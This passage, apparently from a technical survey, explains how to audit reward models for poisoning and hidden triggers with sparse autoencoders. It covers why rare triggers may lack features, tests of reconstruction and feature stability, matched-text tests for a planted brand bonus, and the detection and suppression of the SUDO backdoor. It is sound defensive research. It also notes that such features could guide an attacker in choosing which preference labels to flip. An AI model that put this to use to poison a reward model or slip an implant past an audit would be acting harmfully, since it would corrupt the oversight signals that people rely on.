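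The choice of training tokens also affects what the dictionary contains. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained on only the last token of each sentence, where they expected the hidden state to summarise the whole sentence. Their largest model scored 73.6 this way and 71.5 when the autoencoder was trained on all tokens. For an audit, training on all tokens is better in early layers, because a string detector would be active on the trigger's own tokens. In late layers, the auditor should include many states from the last token of the full input, since the output layer uses only that token. It is often a special marker that closes the response. Some analyses skip special tokens (Sun and colleagues left them unedited when they suppressed features), so the auditor should check that the marker is included.

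### Why a rare trigger may have no feature

A trigger may be too rare in the training text for the dictionary to learn a feature for it. Suppose the trigger string occurs once per 100 million tokens of ordinary text and the auditor trains on 125 million tokens. The expected number of occurrences is

125,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1.25

If occurrences are independent, the string has a 29% chance of never appearing (e^(−1.25)) and a 64% chance of appearing at most once.

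Even if the string occurred a few times, using one of the dictionary's limited features on it would do little to reduce the total training error. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many dictionaries on GPT-2. The features that other training runs failed to reproduce were the rarer ones, but even these were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or 225,000 tokens in a corpus of 125 million. To reduce the total error by as much as one of these features, a trigger's feature would have to reduce the error 180,000 times as much at each occurrence.

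Some training methods would also repurpose the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues treated a feature as dead if it was inactive for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens, and used an extra loss term to push dead features towards explaining other errors. A trigger that occurs once per 100 million tokens would be absent for about 12,000 batches at a time. Korznikov and colleagues excluded features active on fewer than one token in a million from their interpretability tests, a cut-off 100 times higher than the trigger's frequency.

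Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly by building artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies. They trained four types of autoencoder on these states, using the correct dictionary size and number of active features. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The rarest artificial features occurred about three times per million states, around 300 times as often as the trigger in the example.

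The auditor has to raise the trigger's share of the autoencoder's training data, which adding more text of the same kind doesn't do. A billion tokens would contain about ten occurrences of the trigger, but every other feature would also have eight times as many occurrences. The original preference data, if available, may already contain a large enough share. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, SUDO appeared in 0.5% of the conversations, so 0.5% of the last-token states would come after the trigger, which is similar to the 0.44% average frequency of the reproducible features in GPT-2. However, 212 poisoned conversations with two responses each provide only 424 such states, which may be too few.

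Without that data, the auditor can add thousands of texts that contain each suspected string to the autoencoder's training data. This should produce features for the strings, but it would do the same in a clean model. Only a SUDO feature's effect on the reward, and not its existence, could then be evidence of an implant. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor cannot know which texts to add.

Well-known target entities are easier. A company name that occurs once per 100,000 tokens would appear about 1,250 times in the same corpus, and public dictionaries are often trained on much larger ones. Pfizer, for example, probably has its own feature or shares one with other drug companies. Poisoning may then only need to change how later layers use that feature, and a borrowed dictionary might still describe the feature well.

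### Testing whether the reconstruction preserves the reward

Before using a dictionary, the auditor should check three things on text not used to train it. The first is the reconstruction error, measured as the mean squared difference between h and ĥ or as explained variance, the share of the variation in hidden states that the dictionary reproduces. The second is the number of active features per token. If this number differs greatly from its value on the training text, the dictionary is probably receiving states it was not trained for. The third is the change in reward when the auditor replaces h with ĥ and runs the remaining layers.

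The third test is needed because a small reconstruction error can still remove much of the reward. Suppose h has length 100 and the error h − ĥ has length 10, so the error is 1% of the squared length. At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, the reward changes by w·(h − ĥ). If w has length 0.5, the reward can change by as much as 5 if the error is parallel to w, or not at all if it is perpendicular.

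An audit needs more than an average over ordinary text. The auditor should also reconstruct both responses in each preference pair and check that the margin between their rewards survives, since errors that shift both rewards equally are harmless. For a suspected implant, the test should include matched texts with and without the suspect content. If SUDO reverses the margin in the original model but not in the reconstructed one, the dictionary has lost the implant, so there is no point searching its features for it. This check is also useful on a planted model, where the testers know the trigger.

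Sun and colleagues applied the three basic tests to borrowed Llama Scope dictionaries on one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, using real user queries. They measured the change in reward as the absolute difference between the original score and the score after reconstruction.

| Measure | Layers 0 to 9 | Above layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.00006 to 0.0041 | Higher by orders of magnitude |
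| Change in reward | 0.65 to 1.14 | Highly variable |
| Active features | 34 to 50 | Erratic, with sharp spikes |

Even at the good layers, the reward changes by 0.65 to 1.14. Nadaf found an average margin of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs in a later version of the same reward model, so this is roughly 10% to 18% of a typical margin. Errors of this size could hide an entity bonus of 0.5, but not one of 3.

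Sun and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders fail at later layers because reward training changed those layers. But they also report in their appendix that the reconstruction error and number of active features on the reward model closely match those on the base model. If that holds at every layer, the autoencoders do about as badly on the base model, which they were made for, and reward training can't be the main cause. Part of the rise in squared error may come from scale, since hidden states tend to grow with depth. Explained variance would correct for this. An auditor should also run the tests on the base model before attributing the failure to the transfer.

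Borrowed dictionaries seem to work best far below layer 29 or so, where Nadaf's Reward Lens showed Skywork's preferences forming. A borrowed dictionary may show that a model detects a name at layer 5, and attribution patching can then estimate how the later layers turn that into reward. But if the poisoned behaviour depends on a combination that forms at layer 20, such as praise together with the name, the early dictionary may have no single feature for it. In that case, the auditor needs a dictionary trained on the reward model's own late layers, and that dictionary has to pass the same tests.

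### How reliable the features are

A dictionary can pass all these tests and still not contain the features the model uses. One reason for doubt is that training twice gives different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In a smaller model, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of eight others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single training run misses meaningful content.

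In the most detailed reply, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and matched features by decoder direction alone. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also spanned similar subspaces from run to run, which suggests that the dictionaries often divided the same region of hidden-state space in different ways.

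This is reassuring for common concepts, but less so for triggers. The unstable features were mostly rare and responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, and a trigger word is the same sort of content. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features, compared with 11% of the stable ones. The unstable features had little effect on average predictions, but a feature that is active once in 100 million tokens can barely change an average and still reverse every margin when it is active.

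The auditor can reduce the problem by training several dictionaries and searching all their features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones, with almost no loss in reconstruction. But keeping only stable features could discard the one that responds to the trigger. The auditor could also use an older design with an L1 penalty. At a similar number of active features, 81% of its features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but its explained variance was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.89.

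Korznikov and colleagues found that random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained the rest. On hidden states from real language models, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. An auditor who finds a feature that is active on Pfizer should therefore check how often a random dictionary produces an equally good one.

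The closest baseline was only partly random, because training could turn each decoder direction by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). Random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a turn that large can raise a decoder direction's cosine with an unrelated direction from near 0 to about 0.6. When the decoder was completely fixed, explained variance was only 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

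Gerasimov and colleagues' results support that reading. When they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability across seeds is therefore a better way to tell learned structure from noise than a plausible description is.

Features can also split. Paulo and Belrose note that a larger dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones, and that a specific feature can keep a general one from activating where it should. A bonus for Pfizer might be divided among features for its vaccines, its shares and its name in headlines, each with a small effect. Ablating related features together helps avoid missing their combined effect. A feature for drug companies might also fail to activate on Pfizer because a more specific feature activates instead. Checking the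 texts on which a feature is unexpectedly inactive helps catch this.

An auditor who has labelled examples of a suspected trigger should start with a plain probe, because it uses the full hidden state, including whatever an autoencoder's reconstruction loses. Korznikov and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks and underperformed in practical applications. However, an autoencoder needs no labels, so it can suggest features that the auditor had not thought to test.

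A sparse autoencoder may also allow more precise changes. When Sun and colleagues suppressed ten formatting features in six reward models, average accuracy stayed within two points of its original level. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states instead lowered average accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But this subtraction was crude, because it removed the same vector from every text, formatted or not. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes only as much of a direction as a text contains, would have been a fairer comparison.

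## Testing whether a suspected phrase, topic or name moves the reward

An auditor who suspects a particular brand, phrase or topic can write texts to test that suspicion and ablate the features that respond to those texts, instead of searching the whole feature dictionary. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write examples that contain the suspect content and, for each one, a counterexample that is the same in every other respect.
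2. Score both sets to see whether the content moves the reward at all.
3. Rank the features by how much more active they are on the examples than on the counterexamples.
4. Ablate the leading features and measure how the reward changes on both sets.
5. Repeat the ablations on fresh texts that played no part in choosing the features.

The last step guards against features that were flagged by chance. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 164 this way, and some of them will look convincing on the texts used to select them.

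### Scoring matched texts

The second step needs no access to hidden states. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran it on a reward model in which they had induced a bias. They trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 choose the best and worst answers by quality. The chosen response contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't in 41.21% of the preference pairs, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of quality.

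For the test, another language model wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, one with "AI" and one without. The reward model scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time, with an average reward of 5.84 compared with 5.23 for the other version. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of this sort, it preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of cases, so the word was not a sign of a better answer. An auditor can also use an independent judge to check that responses with the suspected content aren't better written than those without it.

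Matched comparisons are hard to construct. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward solutions with 1,000 low-reward ones, but the high-reward solutions were longer, so a feature that only tracks length would separate the two sets. When testing a brand name, an auditor can avoid this problem by replacing it with another name that has the same number of tokens.

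If the suspect content belongs in the prompt, the response should stay fixed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and found that an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave identical responses systematically higher rewards under white and male prompts. Scoring one response per prompt is enough to detect such a shift, but not to detect a trigger that reverses preferences, such as SUDO.

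### An early demonstration

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, tried most of this procedure on a reward model built on GPT-J, an open language model. They trained gated autoencoders at six layers, each with 32,000 features. They selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps between the chosen and rejected rewards from about 155,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset. They then used attribution patching to shortlist 300 of the 32,000 features and ablated those one at a time.

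One feature was active on the phrase "I don't know". Removing the feature raised the reward of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's reward unchanged, because the feature was inactive there. The increase of 1.23 is nearly as large as the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses, which was 1.36 on the part of the dataset used to train the model. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, the model still scored it below the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France.

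Features for parts of web addresses, which are much more common in the rejected responses of the training data, lowered the reward. Four features connected with "Thank you" raised it. One of these was active on "No problem!" only when "Thank you" came before it. A single feature can therefore represent a combination of phrases, and an implant for praise of Pfizer might use such a feature.

Ablating features usually removed only part of an effect. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not close the reward gap between a response with an address and one without. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to correct answers raised their reward, and ablating four features returned the reward to its original level for only two of those answers.

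The test on repeated text had the best controls. Riggs and Brinkmann averaged over five questions and four paraphrases, and found that ablation affected exact repeats most, paraphrases slightly and unrelated baselines not at all. Even here they needed a second feature, active on punctuation after repeated text, and some of the gap remained. The rest may come from the later layers, where their autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states poorly.

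### The names that did nothing

The search also found features for famous people's names and film titles, the closest match among its results to a planted brand, but Riggs could not use them to change the reward of new texts. Riggs suspected that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list, but did not test this.

If that guess is right, ablating a film feature in a list of films changes the reward because of the list, and adding one film title to a plain answer doesn't change it. Other explanations are possible. The features came from real conversations, while the test texts were all under 100 tokens. Inserting a name also activates other features, whose effects on the reward may cancel out.

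Whatever the cause, a name feature can have a large effect on the reward for the texts where it was found, even if mentioning the name doesn't raise the reward. As far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned this model, so an auditor who found a strong feature for Pfizer and did no further tests could easily report an implant that does not exist.

The failure doesn't suggest that the test would miss a real implant. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned models usually scored responses that mentioned the target entity above the originally preferred ones, so inserting favourable mentions into new responses should move the reward a lot. The auditor should treat that insertion as the main test and the feature's rank as a clue.

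### Whether reading examples would do as well

A commenter on the post asked whether the autoencoders were needed. Someone could instead read high-scoring examples, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", edit a few answers and see how the score changes. According to the commenter, AI laboratories already do this and find strong spurious preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

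Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and also isolate effects. For example, a person who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may remove the final full stop without noticing, and the feature activations would show that the edit had changed something else that affects the reward. The point about matching is fair, but Riggs did not run the comparison the commenter asked for.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) gives the objection some support by showing that explanations of a few dozen scored pairs can uncover broad biases. It generated written explanations for 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and arrived at six candidate biases. Training on pairs built around such biases made three reward models more robust.

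A small random sample can easily miss rare content. If 0.5% of pairs contain a trigger, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none (0.995^50). An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can avoid this problem by writing it into the texts, but that works equally well with or without an autoencoder. Features have a narrower benefit after the scores show that a name moves the reward. The features involved may help the auditor find other content with the same effect, such as a subsidiary's name or a slogan the auditor had not thought to test.

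### Ranking features by activation

Riggs and Brinkmann ranked features by their estimated effect on the reward. Ranking by activation takes less compute because it needs only forward passes, and several later studies do it with different formulas.

*SAFER* looked for safety features by comparing chosen and rejected responses. It summed each feature's activations over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), reading only the last token of each sentence, and computed a contrastive score:

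s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 3/103 = 0.03, even though it was active only on chosen responses. The constant keeps rare features from ranking high by chance, but it would also lower the score of a feature for a rare trigger. Writing the trigger into half of the texts raises that feature's total and largely fixes this.

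Sun and colleagues used matched texts to find the features behind a bias towards Markdown formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with Markdown and then remove only the markup, which left 500 pairs with the same words after filtering. For each feature they took the difference in average activation between the two versions, then computed a strength-stability score:

score = μ/(σ + ε)

Here μ is the mean difference over the pairs and σ is its spread, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features, and ε is a small constant. The score favours features that respond to formatting in every pair over those that respond strongly in a few. Because ε is small, a tiny but consistent difference can also score highly, so an auditor who uses the formula should set a minimum mean difference.

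Averaging over tokens also suits names poorly. A feature that activates on only one token of a 200-token response, with a value of 8, averages 0.04. Taking the maximum over tokens would work better for a brand name.

The results also depend on the number of pairs. When Sun and colleagues used 50 pairs instead of 500, only three of the ten selected features stayed the same, and suppressing the new set lowered the reward model's average accuracy by 3.9 points. With 100 pairs, six of the ten stayed the same and accuracy did not fall.

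None of these scores measures what a feature does to the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied how such scores differ from features' effects on output in text-generating models. In one example, which they picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

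Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, predictions from gradients got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a probe fitted to the activations. The probe may have done poorly partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature active only on earlier tokens. But Guo and colleagues also prove that no statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can determine an intervention's effect when the intervention pushes the hidden state in a direction in which ordinary texts don't vary. Those texts show how the output changes only along the directions in which they differ.

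In the same study, features selected by gradients had larger average ablation effects on held-out prompts than features selected by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. An auditor should therefore make two shortlists, one by activation difference and one by attribution patching, and ablate the features on both.

### From ranked features to changed rewards

*SAFER* had GPT-4o rate its highest-scoring features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on texts that activated them, and kept 32 features rated 5. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. GPT-4o therefore read the texts much as people did, but this agreement isn't evidence that the features affect the reward.

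Feature descriptions can also mislead. *SAFER* lists one feature as unsafe that both a person and GPT-4o described as being about avoiding violence and harm. Sun and colleagues found a Markdown feature with the automatic description "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but it activated most strongly on the double asterisks that mark bold text. An auditor should read the activating texts and treat the description as a guess.

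*SAFER* provides little causal evidence. It tested one feature that is active on refusals and discouragement of harm. Multiplying the feature by five raised the rewards of the chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The chat pairs are a sensible control, but the test covers only one feature and 40 pairs, and a fivefold increase may produce hidden states that no real text would.

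A retraining experiment gives stronger, though indirect, evidence. *SAFER* used the 32 features to rank preference pairs by how strongly they favoured safe behaviour, flipped the labels of the top 5%, and trained a new 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its safety score on RewardBench fell from 94.86 to 75.14, while its chat score rose slightly. Flipping a random 5% lowered the safety score only to 93.92. The features had identified the pairs that mattered for safety, so an attacker with a similar dictionary could use it to choose which few labels to flip.

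In a more thorough causal test, Sun and colleagues suppressed the ten highest-scoring Markdown features in six reward models and measured accuracy on RM-Bench, a public benchmark that varies the formatting of correct and incorrect responses.

| RM-Bench split | Better formatted response | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | −5.1 points |
| Normal | Neither | −1.0 point |
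| Hard | The incorrect one | +7.3 points |

The opposite changes on Easy and Hard are better evidence of a formatting bonus than the gain on Hard alone. If the features carry such a bonus, removing them should hurt when the bonus favours the correct response and help when it favours the incorrect one. The intervention also replaced the hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, so some of the change may be reconstruction error.

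The same method worked on a bias more like a suspected phrase. Adding expressions such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses in 200 maths and coding pairs lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. These changes are small, as the 4.5-point drop represents only nine pairs.

A feature's effect has to be measured on the suspect model. Sun and colleagues selected Markdown features on a Skywork reward model, then suppressed them in Tulu 3's reward model, which has the same base. Accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. When they instead suppressed features selected on the Tulu model, it fell only to 86.4%.

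Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, call their method "backdoor correction", which can confuse readers looking for work on poisoning. The term comes from causal inference and does not refer to an attack. If a factor Z influences both X and Y, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other, and statisticians call the route X ← Z → Y a backdoor path. To block the path, the analyst calculates the expected value of Y at each value of Z and averages the results, weighted by how common each value is.

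A process reward model scores each step of a maths solution, and some stylistic patterns raise a step's score whether or not the step is correct. To find features tied to these patterns, Song and colleagues labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly, then used a t-test to find features whose activation differed between these and all other steps. They then set those features to a range of values, rescored each step and took the weighted average of the scores.

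Using the adjusted scores to select solutions raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K, two sets of maths problems. The experiment also intervened on random features as a control, which every audit should copy. This changed almost nothing, whereas intervening on the selected features lowered the scores of the wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average.

*SAFER*, Sun and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all searched for known content, of which they could collect hundreds of examples. Riggs and Brinkmann started from large gaps in reward, but the features they tested were for phrases that anyone would recognise. Nobody had hidden the content in any of these studies. Hahm and colleagues planted a bias, but they measured it through scores and did not look for it in the hidden states. We therefore can't tell from these successes how often the procedure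 would find a feature for a rare trigger, which may have no feature in the dictionary. If matched texts show a clear effect on the reward and no feature explains it, the auditor should trust the scores.

### A worked test for one brand

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has poisoned a reward model in favour of Zelbrook, an invented maker of coffee machines. The control is Harnwick, an invented rival that is about as well known. The auditor collects 400 prompts about kitchen equipment and writes four responses to each, which praise or criticise a machine from one of the two brands. Within each tone, only the name differs. Half of the prompts are for choosing features and the other half are for the final test, which gives these average rewards:

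| Tone | Zelbrook | Harnwick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Criticism | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

If the difference for praise has a standard deviation of 2.0 across the 200 prompts, its standard error is 2.0/√200 = 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 2.8. The name alone adds almost nothing to the reward. An auditor who tested only critical reviews would have missed the implant.

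The auditor then compares activations on the first 200 prompts and ablates the leading features on the other 200. All figures below are for praise, and the last column is the change for Zelbrook minus the change for Harnwick.

| Feature | Activation, Zelbrook | Activation, Harnwick | Change in reward, Zelbrook | Change in reward, Harnwick | Effect specific to Zelbrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the name Zelbrook | 6.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
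| B: praise of Zelbrook | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| C: praise of any product | 5.0 | 4.8 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| A and B together | – | – | −1.9 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Average of 20 random features | – | – | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Feature A has the largest difference in activation, 6.0, but removing it has little effect. Feature C has a sizeable effect on the reward, but that effect is nearly the same for both brands. Feature B accounts for most of the bonus. Removing A and B together reduces the gap between the brands from 2.5 to 0.7, so the two features account for 72% of the gap and the rest is unexplained.

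With a single control brand, the auditor can't tell a bonus for Zelbrook from a penalty on Harnwick. To distinguish them, the auditor can score the same praise texts with 20 other brand names. If the average rewards for those brands all lie between 1.5 and 2.8, Harnwick's 2.1 is typical and Zelbrook's 4.6 is unusually high.

Zelbrook stands out because its reward of 4.6 is far above the next highest, 2.8. Ranking first among 21 brands would mean little by itself, because a clean model would rank any given brand first about one time in 21. An auditor who tested 40 suspects against 20 controls each would expect about two of them to rank first by chance.

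## Detecting a known trigger inside a poisoned reward model

The most direct evidence about finding an implant comes from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Rando and Tramèr deliberately poisoned by including the trigger SUDO in 10% of its training data. Liu, Chen, Martín-Urcelay and Croce examined this model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026). They trained a classifier to recognise preferences that SUDO had reversed, then suppressed the features that respond to SUDO to see whether the original preferences came back. Both experiments worked well, but both used examples of a trigger that the researchers knew from the start.

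### From two responses to a verdict

The experiment started with 2,312 preference pairs from the harmlessness test set of Anthropic's HH data. The poisoned model ranked 73.9% of them correctly. Inserting SUDO just before the final "Assistant:" tag reversed the ranking in 92.5% of those, which left 1,580 pairs. Each provided two examples for the classifier, one without SUDO and one with it.

1. Run the model on the prompt with each response and take the hidden states at layer 12.
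2. Encode them with a gated sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 features.
3. Average each feature's activation over the tokens of the response.
4. Subtract one response's averages from the other's and take absolute values.
5. Give the resulting 16,384 numbers to a two-layer classifier, trained on 70% of the examples and tested on the other 30%, about 950 examples.

Taking the absolute value has the useful side effect of hiding the sign of the margin from the classifier. The margin between the better and the worse response was positive in every example without SUDO and negative in every example with it. Given signed differences, the classifier could have succeeded by using the sign alone, without learning anything about SUDO.

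Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only about 16 million tokens from the harmlessness part of HH, and released it with others in *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation* (2026). The public HH data doesn't contain the planted trigger, SUDO, so the autoencoder probably has no feature for that string. Such a feature may not have been necessary, because the classifier uses the response tokens, whose representations the trigger has already changed. Many features that were rarely active without SUDO became strongly active with it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text can therefore reveal the effects of a rare trigger, provided the auditor can insert the trigger.

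The table compares this classifier with one of the same design that used the raw hidden states instead of the features. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random triggered example a higher score than a random untriggered one, so guessing would score 50%. The second dataset, TruthfulQA, consists of factual questions.

| Dataset | Classifier input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Raw hidden states | 54.3% | 61.1% |
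| Anthropic HH | Autoencoder features | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Raw hidden states | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Autoencoder features | 99.3% | 100.0% |

### Why the raw hidden states did so badly

Liu and colleagues describe the separation as nearly invisible in raw hidden states. But the encoder computes every feature from the hidden state, so any information about SUDO in the features must also be in the hidden state. The gap between the two more likely depends on what remains after the averaging and subtraction.

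Suppose SUDO adds 4 to one number in the hidden states of both responses, A and B, and swaps a second number between them. Suppose also that the autoencoder has a feature whose activation is max(0, first number − 3).

| Quantity | A and B without SUDO | A and B with SUDO | Absolute difference without SUDO | Absolute difference with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1.0, 0.6 | 5.0, 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
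| Second number | 1.0, −1.0 | −1.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Feature | 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

A probe that read the first number from a single response would detect SUDO every time. After the subtraction, SUDO can't be detected from either raw number. It can still be detected from the feature, which is inactive for both responses when SUDO is absent and active at different strengths when it is present. In this example, the autoencoder's advantage comes entirely from applying a threshold before the subtraction. A random dictionary with thresholds might gain much of the same advantage. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines would be a good way to test this.

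Averaging over tokens may also have hurt the results. The average covers only response tokens, so it leaves out the hidden state of SUDO itself, and in a long response it could dilute an effect that is strongest in the first few tokens. Raw states did much better on TruthfulQA, and the TruthfulQA answers that Liu and colleagues print are very short (one is just "Georgia"), which fits dilution, although the datasets differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues call other ways of pooling tokens "equally compatible" with their method, but their reported results use the mean.

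A later version of the paper added two more classifiers for HH that don't use the autoencoder. A linear probe on raw states reached 53.3%. A two-layer classifier on principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, reached 34.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to sparse features. But both classifiers probably used the same pairwise differences as the original baseline. If so, they share its limitation and can't show whether the gain is specific to sparse features.

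The 34.5% is itself strange, because a classifier that had learned nothing should score about 50%, and with some 950 test examples, sampling error is only about 1.6 points. The way the examples were split may be the cause. Liu and colleagues describe the split as random and stratified, and do not mention keeping the two versions of a pair together. If they assigned examples independently, about 70% of test examples had a near-identical counterpart with the opposite label in the training set. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example would get all of those wrong and half of the rest right, for an accuracy of 15%. A weaker version of this effect could produce 34.5%, and it would also lower the accuracy of the other raw-state classifiers. The autoencoder's 92.7% would then, if anything, be too low.

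So these results don't change the earlier advice to start with a plain probe. The probe's input should be the hidden states of one text at a time, taken at the trigger, the end of the prompt and the last token.

### Suppressing the features that respond to SUDO

To test whether the reward depends on the features that respond to SUDO, Liu and colleagues changed the hidden states and scored the responses again.

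They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose when SUDO was present and selected the top 200, about 1.2% of the dictionary. They then replaced each layer-12 hidden state h with

h′ = ĥ − (1 − η)(sum of fⱼdⱼ over the selected features)

where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and fⱼ and dⱼ are a feature's activation and decoder direction. Setting η to 0 would remove the selected features exactly. The reported results use η = −0.001, which is almost the same.

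The table gives the results for HH on the 30% of pairs (about 474) not used to select the features. The unmodified model scores 100% without SUDO and 0% with it because the experiment kept only pairs that the model ranked correctly until SUDO was added.

| Change to the model | Correct without SUDO | Correct with SUDO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Raw steering | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| Suppress 200 random features | 95.8% | 14.1% |
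| Learned correction | 97.7% | 21.3% |
| Suppress the 200 selected features | 95.6% | 95.1% |

Suppressing the selected features restored about 451 of the 474 reversed preferences and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 41.8% to 41.3%. On TruthfulQA, it restored 95.5% of the reversed preferences. Suppressing random features, a control that Liu and colleagues added in the later version, did almost the same damage to ordinary pairs but restored only 14.1% of the reversed ones, so the choice of features accounts for most of the effect. But when Liu and colleagues reversed preferences by paraphrasing the responses, suppressing the selected features worked barely better than suppressing random ones, restoring 35.4% compared with 34.8%.

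The control would be fairer if it suppressed equally active features. Most features are inactive on any given text, so 200 random ones probably remove much less from the hidden state than 200 chosen for their high activation. Another run could replace h with ĥ and suppress nothing, which would show how much of the 14.1% comes from reconstruction alone. An autoencoder trained without SUDO may fail to reproduce part of the trigger's effect.

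It is also unclear how many features the implant depends on. Liu and colleagues attribute their success to triggers activating a concentrated set of features, but they suppressed 200 at a time. Five of those might account for the whole effect, or it might be spread across all 200. This matters to an auditor who wants to identify the trigger by reading the features, because 200 features with small individual effects would be hard to interpret.

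### Why the other two corrections failed

Raw steering takes the average difference between triggered and untriggered hidden states and subtracts a multiple of it from the hidden states of every text. Liu and colleagues report results for a multiple of five. Because the method subtracts the same vector for both responses, much of the effect on their rewards may cancel in the margin. The intervention left 98.1% of ordinary rankings correct and 99.2% of triggered ones wrong, so it hardly changed the rankings. Fein and colleagues' projection would have been a fairer comparison, as it would have been for Sun and colleagues' version of raw steering.

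The learned correction adds a number to each response's score without changing the reward model. A linear layer computes that number from the rescaled autoencoder features. The correction restored 92.0% of the preferences that Liu and colleagues had reversed by appending phrases to the responses, such as a warning that the answer may be harmful. With SUDO, it restored only 21.3%.

The difference between additive and preference-reversing implants may explain this. An appended phrase raises or lowers the reward of the response that contains it, so a correction can cancel the change by adding the opposite amount. Correcting for SUDO requires raising the safe response's reward and lowering the harmful one's only when SUDO is in the prompt, a condition that a linear layer can't easily represent.

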